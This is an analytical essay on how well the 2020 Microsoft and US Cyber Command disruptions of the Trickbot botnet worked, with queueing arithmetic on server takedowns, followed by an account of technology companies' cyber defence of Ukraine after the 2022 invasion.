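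Seymour's distinction between reversible and permanent measures is sensible, but it wouldn't have prevented the No-IP outage, because that seizure was temporary and still cut off millions of subdomains. A better way to decide how quickly a court should act would be to consider how many innocent people share the infrastructure. If a domain carries only malware, the court can shut it down without a hearing. If legitimate customers also depend on the domain, the judge could hear the provider in a closed session before signing the order, or appoint an independent expert if there is real evidence that the provider is helping the criminals.

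## Did the 2020 Trickbot seizure work, and how long do seizures last?

Microsoft's 2020 action against the Trickbot botnet worked for a few weeks, long enough to cover the US presidential election that Microsoft wanted to protect. But the people behind Trickbot went on attacking hospitals and companies with other malware, and by 2021 they had rebuilt much of the botnet. Outsiders can judge this case better than most because several security firms with no part in Microsoft's lawsuit were already tracking Trickbot and published what they saw.

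### What Trickbot did

Trickbot appeared in 2016 as a tool for emptying bank accounts. When the owner of an infected computer logged in to a bank, the malware took over the web browser and copied the password while the login looked normal. Its makers built it in modules so they could add functions, and they sold other criminals access to infected computers. The law professor Robert Chesney (2020), in *Persistently Engaging TrickBot*, puts the number of infected devices at between one and three million. The operators dealt only with customers who had a long history in the criminal underworld, but North Korean agents got access at least once.

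By 2020 defenders worried most about ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Trickbot often delivered a strain called Ryuk. Microsoft's *New action to combat ransomware ahead of U.S. elections* (2020) lists Ryuk attacks on the city of Durham in North Carolina, an IT provider for 110 nursing homes and several hospitals. In September 2020 Ryuk locked the systems of Universal Health Services, which ran more than 400 facilities in the United States and Britain, and staff had to use paper records. Microsoft's announcement also mentions a woman in Germany who died after ransomware hit the hospital where she had sought emergency care. Ellen Nakashima wrote in *Cyber Command has sought to disrupt the world's largest botnet* (2020) that it was unclear whether Trickbot was involved in that attack.

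Microsoft timed its operation to the election on 3 November because ransomware could have locked voter rolls or the systems that report results. Tom Burt, the Microsoft executive in charge, asked people to imagine an attack on four or five precincts on election day, which would feed existing doubts about whether the results were valid. Sanger and Perlroth (2020), in *Microsoft takes down a risk to the election*, quote him but also report officials as saying that nobody had yet aimed Trickbot at voting infrastructure. Chesney saw no public evidence of a specific plot, though he thought the government might have some.

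### The military strikes of September and October

US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, acted against Trickbot before Microsoft did. On 22 September, someone with access to the botnet's control servers sent the infected computers a new configuration file. The computers used these files to find the control servers, but the new one gave the address 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to mean itself, so they could not get orders from the real servers. A second false file followed on 1 October. KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported that the intruder had also added millions of fake victim records to Trickbot's database, which would have made the real ones harder to find.

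At first, nobody outside government knew who was responsible. Intel 471, a company that tracks criminal hackers, noticed the first strike the day it happened because it runs software that imitates an infected computer. The company guessed that a vigilante researcher was behind the strike. On 9 October, Nakashima reported in the Washington Post, citing four unnamed US officials, that Cyber Command was the attacker. The command declined to comment, but another official confirmed the operation to CyberScoop (*Cyber Command, Microsoft take action against TrickBot botnet before Election Day*).

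The operators restored working configuration files within a day of the first strike and took longer after the second. Intel 471 thought the operators had very likely lost several thousand computers. Alex Holden of Hold Security, who was also watching, told Nakashima that most activity resumed within two to three days, and that some of the criminals had expressed their frustration to each other in capital letters.

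According to Intel 471's *Trickbot down, but is it out?* (2020), Trickbot's operators quickly identified valuable targets among their infected machines and installed a second tool there, such as Cobalt Strike. They could keep working inside those networks while Trickbot was down. The organizations most at risk of ransomware therefore gained the least from the false configuration files.

Cyber Command didn't expect to shut Trickbot down permanently. Its commander, General Paul Nakasone, followed a doctrine called persistent engagement, which aims to wear an opponent down through repeated interference. Chesney defends the operation on those terms, arguing that criminals who are repairing servers have less time for attacks, and that a government that shows it can get inside their network gives them a reason to stay away from the election. The operation plausibly left them less time for attacks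 during the days when the servers were down, but any deterrent effect would be hard to detect.

### Microsoft's lawsuit and its partners

On 6 October Microsoft and FS-ISAC, an organization through which financial companies share threat information, sued Trickbot's operators in federal court in Virginia. Microsoft had sued the operators of Waledac in the same court ten years earlier. Microsoft had analyzed about 61,000 samples of Trickbot, and ESET had analyzed 125,000 samples and 40,000 configuration files. Lumen's Black Lotus Labs gave the lawyers a list of control servers. Symantec and NTT, a Japanese telecommunications company, also contributed. The judge allowed the group to disable the servers' addresses, make the servers' contents inaccessible, suspend services to the operators and block the operators from buying or leasing replacements.

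The Trickbot case was the first of its kind in which Microsoft made a copyright claim. The journalist Brett Winterford, in *Cyber Command and Microsoft pile in on TrickBot*, explains that Trickbot's files were often disguised as Windows components, which Microsoft argued violated its rights in the software. Microsoft wanted a precedent it could use abroad, since more countries have copyright laws than computer-crime laws. In the comments on *US Cyber Command and Microsoft Are Both Disrupting TrickBot*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, readers worried that Microsoft could one day use the same argument against legitimate programs it disliked. One reader replied that honest programs disclose their changes to users while malware hides them, which seems a workable distinction.

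Mike Benjamin, the head of Black Lotus Labs, told Winterford that the case also gave large network operators legal cover to act against Trickbot's servers more broadly. Lumen began null-routing the servers, discarding any traffic addressed to them. Microsoft planned to ask providers in about 20 other countries, beyond the court's reach, to respect the order voluntarily.

Paul Vixie of Farsight Security, a security company, doubted that this would be enough, saying that too many of the addresses lay "behind uncooperative national borders" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2020). But Benjamin thought the effort worthwhile if it removed even half the places in the world where the criminals could run servers.

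Microsoft announced the operation on 12 October and claimed that Trickbot's operators would "no longer be able to initiate new infections" or activate ransomware they had already planted. That claim was premature. Intel 471's *Recent Trickbot disruption operation likely to have only short-term impact* (2020) counted 19 working control servers that day. The operators were giving infected computers 50 server addresses, only four of which were on the list Microsoft had taken to court. Four other entries on Microsoft's list had last been active between April and July. By 15 October another botnet, Emotet, was helping to spread Trickbot to new victims.

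Trickbot also had two backup channels that a court order could hardly disrupt. One used Tor, a network that hides where a server is. The other used EmerDNS, a domain-name system with no central registry that a judge could give orders to. Winterford suggested that businesses can probably block Tor and EmerDNS on their own networks, and that this might explain why the criminals kept the channels in reserve.

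### What the 94% figure counted

Microsoft soon reported better results in *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020), with 120 of 128 servers, or 94%, disabled by 18 October. Microsoft had disabled 62 of the 69 servers it first targeted. The other seven were household routers and similar devices that the criminals had infected and were using as part of their control system. Internet providers had to clean those without cutting off their owners. The operators then tried to bring 59 new servers online, and Microsoft disabled 58.

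Microsoft was right to include the new servers. Otherwise it could have reported near-total success against its original list while the criminals ran the botnet from replacements. But the percentage of servers disabled can rise while the botnet recovers. Suppose the operators had added 590 servers and Microsoft had disabled 580 of them. The percentage would have risen to 97%, but 17 servers would have been working instead of eight. The number still running is therefore more informative, though it leaves out any servers Microsoft hadn't found. Microsoft also warned against reading too much into a snapshot from a single day.

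Three firms that weren't among Microsoft's named partners measured the botnet in different ways. Intel 471 tested whether its control servers responded. Proofpoint, an email-security company, counted Trickbot's spam, and Dark Reading published the figures in *Trickbot Tenacity Shows Infrastructure Resistant to Takedowns*. Holden gave CyberScoop an estimate of new infections.

| What the firm measured | Earlier | Later |
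| --- | --- | --- |
| Working control servers (Intel 471) | 19 on 12 October | None found on 6 November |
| Spam messages per campaign (Proofpoint) | 4,000 to 5,000 in early September | About 1,000 after 12 October |
| New infections per day (Hold Security) | Thousands before the two operations | Hundreds in the days afterwards |

Intel 471's numbers are especially credible because the company had publicly predicted that the operation would have only a short-term effect, then revised its view on 20 October. According to CyberScoop's *TrickBot really is on the run after Microsoft, Cyber Command disruption* (2020), none of the control servers listed in a Trickbot sample could still respond, and the few Trickbot control servers that still worked were in Brazil, Colombia, Indonesia and Kyrgyzstan. Intel 471 also came to believe that Microsoft had affected servers beyond the reach of American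 courts, which Vixie had thought would be the hard part.

Microsoft's seizure doesn't account for all of the decline. Proofpoint saw at least 37 control servers in early September and only about a dozen by early October, before Microsoft had announced the seizure. Cyber Command's strikes took place during that period and may explain some of the drop.

### Why one big strike isn't enough

Microsoft went beyond its first list of targets by returning to court for new orders as the criminals added servers. In some cases it found a new server, identified the hosting company, chose a legal method and had the server disabled in less than three hours. One hosting company acted within six minutes of hearing from Microsoft.

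A simple result from the mathematics of queues shows why speed matters so much. Little's law says that the average number of things in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they stay. For a botnet:

servers alive = new servers per day × average lifetime in days

As an illustration, if the criminals set up five servers a day and each stays online for two days, they have ten running on average. If defenders find and disable each new server after six hours (0.25 days), the average falls to 5 × 0.25 = 1.25.

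Now suppose the defenders destroy all ten servers in one raid and do not repeat it. New servers again last two days each. The criminals, still adding five a day, have five servers after one day and ten after two, so the raid sets them back two days. That rate is close to what happened in October 2020. Microsoft's figure of 59 new servers works out to about five a day counting from the court hearing on 6 October, or ten a day counting from the announcement on the 12th.

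Even an average of 1.25 live servers leaves the criminals with a usable botnet. If new servers start up at random times, the chance that none is running at a given moment is e^(−1.25), or about 29%, so the criminals can still reach their infected computers about 71% of the time. To cut that to 10%, the defenders would have to bring the average down to roughly 0.1 servers. At five new servers a day, each one could then stay up for only about half an hour. A hosting provider that acts within six minutes is therefore much more valuable than one that takes a day to respond.

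The criminals can respond by setting up servers faster. If they double the rate, they double the number online. This takes time and money, and Microsoft saw signs that the Trickbot group was putting its effort into rebuilding instead of new attacks. But defenders also have to spend time and money for as long as they pursue the servers. Microsoft had promised to keep returning to court until election day, and a company has to decide how long to continue after the original reason for the operation has passed.

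### Did the two operations help or hinder each other?

When two groups plan to attack the same target, they normally need deconfliction, or checking that neither will spoil the other's work. There is no public sign that Cyber Command and Microsoft did this. Winterford reports that private analysts planning a takedown in late September were surprised to find somebody ahead of them. Sanger and Perlroth describe the military effort as apparently uncoordinated with Microsoft's. Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict at Columbia University who has worked on the subject in the White House, says in *When Should U.S. Cyber Command Take Down Criminal Botnets?* (2021) that people confirmed this to him off the record.

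The two operations could well have complemented each other. Cyber Command could break into servers anywhere without asking a hosting company, but Trickbot's operators repaired the damage within days. Microsoft depended on hosting companies and network operators, but it could take down replacement servers as they appeared. Trickbot's operators had just lost thousands of infected computers, so they were probably less able to cope with Microsoft's campaign.

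The strikes could also have hindered Microsoft. The criminals learned from them that somebody was inside their system a few days before Microsoft's lawyers went to court with a list of addresses, and operators who feel watched may move to new ones. The false configuration files could have complicated the investigation too, because an infected machine that contacts itself doesn't lead an analyst to the control servers. Intel 471 found that only four of Microsoft's listed addresses were still in circulation on 12 October. That is consistent with the strikes having prompted the operators to move, but it doesn't prove it, because they changed addresses all the time. They had listed 579 since the beginning of August, of which Intel 471 could confirm 60 as working.

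Healey thinks the military's involvement may have been unnecessary or even harmful, though he doesn't point to specific damage. He would allow such an operation only if the threat is imminent, severe, mostly overseas, and tied to a hostile state, and if either nobody else is dealing with it effectively or the military can add something unique. In his judgment, Trickbot met the first four conditions but failed the last because Microsoft, with a decade of experience in takedowns, was already at work. He still welcomed the strike as a one-off.

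His last condition is hard to apply because it would work only if companies and Cyber Command told each other about operations in advance. Cyber Command first struck on 22 September, two weeks before Microsoft appeared in court, and Microsoft was keeping its plans secret. The military had no good way of knowing that Microsoft was about to act unless Microsoft had told it.

### The ransomware attacks continued

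While Trickbot's servers were disappearing, the group behind it switched to BazarLoader, a program that shared code and infrastructure with Trickbot. Intel 471 reports that investigators responding to Ryuk attacks that autumn were finding BazarLoader where they would previously have found Trickbot. Researchers and the US government's cyber agency were seeing more Ryuk attacks at the time. Hospitals were also coming under attack, so the drop in Trickbot servers did not mean the threat had gone away.

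On 24 October, the phones and computer networks went down at Ridgeview Medical Center's three hospitals in Minnesota. Two days later, according to WIRED, a senior Trickbot member who called himself Target wrote to a colleague about "how fast, hospitals and centers reply". Campus Safety's *Pro-Russia Hackers Targeted More than 400 U.S. Hospitals in 2020* (2022) relays press reports that the group planned to extort 428 hospitals during the pandemic, and that the Department of Homeland Security and Cyber Command disrupted the plan. About 30 hospitals had been infected by the end of October, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia-based cybercriminals have targeted more than 400 U.S. hospitals in cyber operations*.

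The same page includes speculation by security professionals that the hospital attacks were revenge for Microsoft's takedown, but the evidence is thin. Ryuk had already hit Universal Health Services in September, before Microsoft acted, though Cyber Command's strikes began that same month. Target's message suggests a simpler motive, that hospitals were easy to frighten into replying quickly. If the attacks were revenge, though, private action led to serious harm to patients who had no say in it. A company planning a seizure should therefore consider how the gang might respond and warn likely victims.

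Hogan-Burney, who ran the Digital Crimes Unit at the time, called the operation "absolutely a success" in an interview for The Daily Beast's *The Pentagon Tried to Take Down These Hackers. They’re Back* (2021). She said Microsoft's main goal was to take down enough infrastructure that it didn't have to worry about Trickbot disrupting the election. Healey agrees that the disruption, which he credits to Cyber Command, seems to have suppressed the botnet long enough. The server counts support them on that narrow point.

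Microsoft and Cyber Command reduced a real risk to the 2020 election, but nobody can say by how much. Nobody has shown publicly that the criminals behind Trickbot meant to attack the election, so a quiet election day was likely anyway. They also had other malware, BazarLoader, which was delivering ransomware to hospitals in the same weeks and could presumably have delivered it to an election office.

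### How Trickbot came back and how it ended

A spam campaign distributed a new version of Trickbot on 9 November, six days after the election. In 2021 the antivirus company Bitdefender found that the operators were improving the module that let them watch and control victims' screens. ESET, which had helped Microsoft with the takedown, told the Daily Beast that the criminals were "back in full swing".

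Microsoft kept acting against Trickbot, though by then it was targeting individual pieces of the network. It sent legal notices around the world and took down Trickbot infrastructure in Afghanistan. In Brazil and other parts of Latin America, it worked with internet providers that went door to door to replace infected routers. Hogan-Burney said that the unit now saw Trickbot as a continuing task, and that arrests were difficult where governments seemed to harbour the criminals. IBM's *Trickbot rising* (2021) reports that the group had also recovered from the arrest of one of its developers that February.

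The group meanwhile grew closer to Conti, a ransomware gang that went from being Trickbot's partner to being its only customer. By the end of 2021 Conti "had essentially acquired TrickBot", according to AdvIntel, a company that monitored both, and several of Trickbot's best developers and managers had joined the gang. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a Ukrainian researcher leaked Conti's internal chats. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the chats confirmed that Conti, Trickbot and Ryuk had overlapping leaders. They also showed that Conti had more than 100 salaried employees and that the Russian authorities left it alone as long as it spared Russian organizations, so an American court order could do very little to its members.

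Intel 471's *Something strange is going on with Trickbot* (2022) reports that Trickbot stayed active throughout 2021, but that the company saw no new campaigns after 28 December. The gang shut the botnet down on 24 February 2022, 16 months after Microsoft's lawsuit. The Record's *TrickBot gang shuts down botnet after months of inactivity* (2022) gives the likely reasons: the malware was old, security products detected it easily, and Conti had been recruiting the gang's members. So Trickbot probably ended because of antivirus companies' routine work and the criminals' own business decision. The seizure may have hastened the end by pushing the group towards BazarLoader, but it didn't force them to quit.

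Between 27 and 29 May 2024, police disrupted the infrastructure of Trickbot and five other botnets in Operation Endgame. Security MEA's *Europol Launches Largest Ever Operation Against Botnets* gives totals of four arrests, more than 100 servers and more than 2,000 domains. These totals cover the whole operation, so they don't show how much of Trickbot was left. Police still found Trickbot infrastructure to disrupt two years after its shutdown, which suggests that botnets can leave usable parts behind after they shut down.

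### Do arrests make takedowns last?

Many of the people who fought Trickbot thought that only arrests would end it. Mark Arena, the head of Intel 471, told Nakashima that the way to succeed completely against cybercriminals is "to lock them up in jail". Christiaan Beek, an engineer at McAfee, told CyberScoop that the most successful takedowns combined a technical blitz with the arrest of the leaders.

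Microsoft first went to court against the Kelihos botnet in 2011, yet Kelihos was still one of the biggest spam operations in the world when Spanish police arrested Peter Levashov, its alleged operator, in April 2017. McAfee said in 2020 that it hadn't reappeared since, so the arrest appears to have stopped Kelihos after years of disruption had failed to.

The Trickbot case shows that this doesn't always happen. The developer arrested in February 2021 was one employee of a large organization, which kept operating. To be effective, an arrest probably has to remove someone the group can't replace. The suspect also has to live in or travel to a country that will make the arrest, and many of Trickbot's leaders had Russian protection.

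Intel 471 suggested another way to make a takedown last, which was to send every infected computer an update that deletes the malware. The criminals would then have to infect new victims instead of connecting the old ones to new servers. Intel 471 acknowledged the legal and ethical problems of changing strangers' computers, and it expected the group to have little trouble rebuilding even then. But new infections take longer to collect than new servers, so the pause would probably be longer.

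### How to read the results of later seizures

Companies usually report what they seized and how much damage the criminals had done, but neither measures how much crime stopped. In 2026, for example, Microsoft seized the infrastructure of RedVDS, a service that criminals used for online fraud, and took its marketplaces and customer portals offline. It worked with Europol and police in the United States, Britain and Germany. Microsoft says that fraud made possible by RedVDS had caused about $70 million in reported US losses since March 2025. One pharmaceutical company lost $7.3 million through business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a trusted contact by email to get a payment.

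These are Microsoft's own figures, and the losses all happened before the seizure. They are a good reason to act against RedVDS, but they can't show whether its customers gave up fraud or rented computers from somebody else afterwards. Microsoft's count of at least 5,000 passwords and other login details stolen by RaccoonO365's customers has the same limitation. Measuring the effect of that seizure would require the number of logins stolen in the months afterwards, including those taken with rival kits.

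A seizure can lose its effect when the group returns at a new address, as Storm-1152 did. The automated removals that Microsoft has used against Lumma should make such a return harder, because they shorten the time each new domain stays up, which is the lifetime in Little's law. They do this only if Microsoft finds new domains soon after they appear and hosts respond quickly.

Announcements tend to combine four results that would be more useful if reported separately: domains or servers lost, attacks prevented, people arrested, and losses that victims avoided. The Trickbot operation was very successful at disabling infrastructure, but it reduced Trickbot attacks for a few weeks and apparently didn't reduce Ryuk attacks at all. The lawsuit led to no known arrests, and nobody has published a credible estimate of the losses avoided. In the Amadey and StealC case, Microsoft counted the victims'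 computers it had cut off from the criminals, which is a better measure of the benefit to victims than a count of domains. A count of how many of those computers were still clean three months later would be better still, especially from a company that hadn't taken part.

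## What did technology companies do to defend Ukraine after February 2022?

Technology companies blocked malware, passed on warnings, moved government data abroad, shielded websites and helped to repair hacked networks. Much of this work was free at first. The companies started some of it on their own, but most of it also needed something from a government, such as a change in the law, a list of priorities or a way to get equipment over the border.

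### The hours around the invasion

Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022) reports that Russian military hackers launched FoxBlade against 19 government bodies and infrastructure operators across Ukraine on 23 February 2022. FoxBlade is a wiper, a kind of malware that destroys data. It overwrites the disk and leaves the computer unable to start. Victims can recover their files only from backups, without the option of paying for their return that ransomware sometimes offers. The hackers typically entered a network through a deceptive email or a similar trick, planted a wiper, and used other code to copy it to more computers, sometimes across a whole ministry.

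Tom Burt, the Microsoft executive who had led the Trickbot operation, gave a different count in NPR's *A digital conflict between Russia and Ukraine rages on behind the scenes* (2022), saying the attack hit 300 systems about ten hours before the first missiles. The two counts are probably compatible, since one ministry can run many systems.

Microsoft's *Digital technology and the war in Ukraine* (2022), published four days after the invasion, says the company immediately told the Ukrainian government when it discovered the FoxBlade malware. Within three hours of the discovery, Microsoft had also added signatures for FoxBlade to Defender, its antivirus software. Accounts place the discovery between a few hours and about ten hours before the invasion, so the update was ready either well before the first missiles or at about the same time.

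Burt then contacted Anne Neuberger at the White House, according to a New York Times report quoted in OODA Loop's *As tanks rolled into Ukraine, so did malware* (2022). A longer extract in CED Solutions' *Tech Firms Join The War* adds that Neuberger asked whether Microsoft would share details of the code with Poland, the Baltic states and other European countries, because she feared it would spread to them. She had made the introductions before midnight in Washington, which is seven in the morning in Kyiv, so some of the conversations that followed may have started after the invasion did.

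An antivirus update can protect a whole country quickly because covering another million machines takes very little extra work. Analysts may need hours to analyze a piece of malware and write a signature for it, but every connected computer that runs the software can then download the signature and block any file that matches.

The update does not help a computer that is offline, uses other antivirus software or has already lost its data. Vendors also often don't update pirated and outdated programs. *Building the digital front line* (Schroeder 2025), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cites Ukrainian officials' estimate that such programs made up more than 80% of the software on the country's networks in 2014 and only 20% in 2020. A vendor's update would probably have reached far fewer computers if the full invasion had come in 2014.

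Attackers can also write new malware. By June 2022 Microsoft had seen Russian hackers use eight destructive programs against 48 Ukrainian organizations. Some versions of Defender can catch malware that nobody has analyzed yet. In March, at a shipping company in Lviv, machine-learning models combined signals from the company's network and Microsoft's cloud to block a wiper the first time they encountered it.

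Microsoft also found that a Defender feature called controlled folder access would weaken the Russian malware. The feature stops untrusted programs from changing files in protected folders. An organization's own technicians normally have to switch it on, which was difficult and sometimes dangerous during an invasion. The Ukrainian government used special legal measures to let Microsoft switch it on remotely, in government offices and across the country.

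That went beyond an ordinary update, because customers normally choose their own settings. Microsoft had done something similar in the 2013 Citadel case, when an American judge let it change settings on infected computers in many countries. This time, the Ukrainian government gave permission for computers in its own country. That is a firmer legal basis than an American court's order for computers abroad, although private owners may still have had no say.

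### Hunting for intruders and warning their targets

Burt told NPR that Microsoft had only "a pinhole view" of Ukraine when the invasion began. Some agencies and businesses used its products, but very few used its cloud, where it can see the most. It could see more as ministries moved their systems to the cloud. Two other US companies, the security firms Mandiant and CrowdStrike, had already been tracking Russian hackers in Ukraine since at least 2014.

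A company that finds an intruder in a customer's network can tell the customer what the intruder is doing and how to remove it. Microsoft warned Ukrainian media companies early in the war and helped them install countermeasures. It also shared intelligence about attacks on government agencies, military institutions and arms manufacturers. *Ukraine's Cyber Defence Evolution* (2026), a brief from NATO CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, adds that Microsoft set up a 24-hour encrypted channel to the Ukrainian government. Not every company could act on a warning. Burt recalled alerting one that replied it couldn't respond because Russian tanks had surrounded its building.

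Microsoft also looked for weaknesses that hackers hadn't used yet. With technology from RiskIQ, a company it had bought, it mapped Ukrainian devices that could be reached from the internet and lacked patches for known flaws. It gave the maps to the government for free, and Ukrainian technicians used them to decide what to fix.

None of the companies saw everything. In *Evaluating the International Support to Ukrainian Cyber Defense*, the interview study that Pell cites, Beecroft (2022) warns that spying is much harder to notice than destruction. Russian hackers could have been reading Ukrainian files on networks where all the known wipers had failed.

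### Moving the government's data abroad

Ukrainian law had long kept government data out of the public cloud. A week before the invasion, the state still ran entirely on servers in government buildings, where a missile could destroy the only copy of a register. GZERO Media's *Brad Smith*, a summary of a talk by Microsoft's president, says the company was moving servers to the cloud weeks before the war, but Microsoft's own report contradicts this.

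Parliament voted for a new law on cloud services on 17 February, and both Microsoft and Amazon say this vote let Ukraine move its data. But the law firm Baker McKenzie noted that lawmakers had added a ban, apparently to this same law, on using foreign data centres to process legally protected personal data. President Zelensky's signature became public only on 16 March, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky signs law on cloud services*.

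Two days later, parliament announced another law, No. 7152, which let state bodies use cloud servers abroad (Verkhovna Rada's *Ukraine strengthens its cybersecurity under the martial law* (2022)). BRDO, the Ukrainian policy organization that drafted it, says the law covers state information and backup copies. The first data transfers, in late February, may therefore have happened before the law allowed them.

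Those transfers began with a lunch at Ukraine's embassy in London on 24 February, the day of the invasion. According to The Stack's *AWS saves Ukraine data*, Liam Maxwell of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, left with a paper list of the records Ukraine most needed to save, including the population register, tax payments and education records.

AWS then sent three Snowballs, rugged storage devices about the size of a suitcase, from Dublin to Poland. They travelled in the hold of an aircraft, and somebody picked them up from the luggage carousel in Kraków, Maxwell told The Irish Times (2022). Ukrainians carried them over the border, and Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future* says they reached Ukraine between late Saturday night and early Sunday.

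A Snowball is useful because large amounts of data move slowly over the internet. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022), each device carried up to 80 terabytes of encrypted data. A steady connection of one gigabit per second would need more than a week to send that much:

80 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 640,000 seconds, or about 7.4 days

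Technicians can instead copy the data onto the device in the server room and ship it to an Amazon data centre. Anyone who steals the device on the way gets only encrypted files. Ukraine also sent much of its data over secure networks.

Ukrinform's *Amazon helps Ukraine move 10 petabytes of data to cloud* reports that Amazon later counted more than 10 petabytes of Ukrainian data in its cloud, from 27 ministries, 18 universities, a large online school and dozens of companies. The companies included PrivatBank, which the Los Angeles Times describes as the country's largest private financial institution. Ten petabytes would fill 125 Snowballs, so the three that crossed the border that weekend could have held only about 2% of the eventual total. The data on them was probably more important than its size suggests, because the government had chosen which records to save first.

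Microsoft says that it worked with Ukraine's digital ministry and more than 90 government officials to move many of the most important systems to the cloud within ten weeks. It helped 20 ministries and more than 100 state agencies and state-owned companies. Adding these numbers to Amazon's could count a ministry twice if it uses both clouds. Burt described the Microsoft copies as at least a backup that agencies could run on if hackers got into their local servers. The copies also protected against conventional weapons, and an early Russian missile attack hit a government data centre.

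### Keeping websites online

Russian hackers also attacked government and bank websites with denial-of-service attacks, which send a site so many requests that it can't answer real visitors. Google and Cloudflare were among the companies that gave Ukrainian users free or additional protection. Such protection typically routes visitors through the company's own network, which discards requests that look like part of the attack and passes the rest on to the website's server. The network can absorb the traffic because it spreads it across many data centres.

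This protection created a new risk during the invasion. Visitors' connections are encrypted, so the shielding company often needs the website's encryption keys to inspect the requests. If it stores the keys on a server in a city that the Russian army captures, soldiers might be able to use them to impersonate the website. Beecroft reports that Cloudflare moved its keys and set up its local servers to become unusable if anyone disconnected them. Russian forces did seize data centres and network equipment in occupied Kherson.

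Google Cloud also gave some organizations credits, which they could spend on its services instead of money.

### Repairs, equipment and the volunteer collaborative

Bitdefender, Cisco, ESET and Sophos also offered Ukrainian users free or extra security services. But many organizations had a greater need for people to install the software or investigate break-ins, which free licences didn't provide, so Britain paid private security companies to work for Ukrainian agencies. The Foreign Office supplied the money and coordination, the National Cyber Security Centre gave technical advice, and the Ukrainian agencies told the companies what to do. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) also paid for private security services.

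Some of the help was hardware. Electricity substations need synchronized clocks to keep the grid running properly, and they often get the time from GPS satellites. Russian jamming blocked GPS signals in Ukraine, which could force outages. Cisco employees developed a network switch that let the grid company, Ukrenergo, keep its substations synchronized without GPS. They then phoned a US official, who put the first shipment on a cargo delivery to Poland. The switches continued to Ukraine by train, and Ukrenergo's engineers installed them.

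To match the many offers of help with those who needed them, Gregory Rattray and other cybersecurity executives founded the Cyber Defense Assistance Collaborative (CDAC), a nonprofit that coordinates companies' aid. By May 2024 it had arranged aid worth $20–30 million, according to one of its representatives.

CDAC's work has since slowed, for several reasons according to Schroeder. Ukraine's requests became more specific, which made an intermediary less useful, and companies that had made contacts in Ukraine could work with them directly. CDAC and its members were also short of money. The first two reasons suggest that CDAC had partly done its job. The lack of money is more worrying, because a volunteer group that can't pay staff will struggle to help a country where companies have no contacts yet.

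### What the aid was worth

The companies put large values on their help, but the figures cover different things.

| Source of aid | Stated value | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, by June 2022 | $239 million | $107 million in technology services for the government's move to the cloud, plus other technology and money for businesses, nonprofits and refugees |
| Amazon | More than $75 million | Cloud support, medical supplies, food, blankets, toys and other relief |
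| CDAC, by May 2024 | $20–30 million | Technology aid that it arranged, some of which its members may also count as their own |

Amazon's $75 million total for its aid to Ukraine includes both cloud support and blankets. Amazon doesn't list them separately, so the total doesn't measure its cyber defence. NATO CCDCOE puts Microsoft's technical support at more than half a billion dollars, but it takes that figure from a 2022 magazine article.

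Companies usually value a free service at the price a customer would have paid. A vendor that gives a ministry 10,000 licences that normally sell for $100 each can announce $1 million in aid, although the extra copies cost it almost nothing. Cloud storage costs more to give away because it uses servers and electricity, and engineers who help Ukraine have less time for paying customers. Large government customers also tend to negotiate discounts, so Ukraine might have paid less than the full price. The $107 million was the amount Microsoft had committed, and it may not have spent all of it by June 2022.

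These figures therefore reflect what Ukraine would have had to buy more than what the companies gave up. A better account would list engineers' hours, computing capacity and equipment separately from licences.

### Who decided what to do

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, says he sent more than 4,000 requests to companies, governments and other organizations in the first month of the war. He had met many technology executives on a trip to Silicon Valley six months earlier. He also used social media to thank companies that helped and criticize those whose business he thought was hurting Ukraine. One executive told Schroeder that the public thanks made companies compete to do more. SpaceX treated one of his tweets as official permission to switch on Starlink, its satellite internet service, in Ukraine.

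Companies nevertheless made important decisions before anyone asked them to. Others started with a request from a government or depended on its help.

| Step | Who started it | What governments did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking FoxBlade | Microsoft | Nothing beforehand |
| Sharing FoxBlade's details with Poland and the Baltic states | The White House | Made the introductions |
| Switching on controlled folder access remotely | Microsoft | Ukraine gave legal authority |
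| Moving records to Amazon's cloud | Ukraine, with a public call for help | Ukraine chose the records and brought the devices in |
| Incident response under the British programme | Britain | Britain paid; Ukraine assigned the tasks |
| Keeping the grid synchronized | Cisco employees | A US official arranged transport |

Microsoft was clearly an independent defender when it blocked FoxBlade. The security companies in the British programme weren't, because Ukrainian agencies chose their work and Britain paid for it. Amazon falls somewhere between, because it could have refused, but Ukraine decided what to save first.

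Companies also consulted governments even when they didn't need permission. In January 2022 Microsoft found destructive malware in several Ukrainian agencies and wanted to say publicly that Russia was responsible. Burt first asked the American and Ukrainian governments whether doing so would disrupt diplomatic talks, and both told him to go ahead. If they had objected, Microsoft would have had to choose between warning its customers publicly and staying silent as the governments wished.

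Google made some of its decisions through an internal task force that looked for ways its products could cause harm. Researchers in California had reportedly used Google Maps traffic data and radar images to spot the Russian advance before officials announced it. Google then turned off live traffic information in Ukraine. But a company can miss dangers that a soldier would notice, and in November 2024 Ukrainian officials complained that a Google Maps update had revealed military positions. Google contacted the government only after the complaint.

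### Why companies helped, and what got in their way

Schroeder interviewed technology executives, most of them anonymously, and also spoke with companies and governments. Nearly every executive she interviewed said it mattered that Russia was so clearly in the wrong. Their explanation is plausible, and Beecroft also found that people he met were genuinely committed to protecting civilians. But executives have good reason to give a moral explanation first, and helping Ukraine was also good for business.

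Many companies already had staff and customers in Ukraine. In 2020 Google opened its second research centre there, and Microsoft signed an agreement that included a planned $500 million investment with two data centres. They had much less to lose in Russia. Schroeder cites a 2024 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, of 18 US technology companies that supported Ukraine's military, government or critical infrastructure. None had significant economic or financial ties to Russia. They could therefore act on their sympathy for Ukraine without a large financial cost, and might hesitate in a war against one of their biggest markets or suppliers.

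The work also taught companies how Russian hackers operate. An executive at a cybersecurity nonprofit called the access it gave them "a gold mine" for threat intelligence firms, which could use what they learned to protect customers elsewhere. Other companies could test their products in wartime and show buyers the results. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company that European regulators had penalized over privacy, received favourable press after Ukraine began using its software to identify Russian soldiers.

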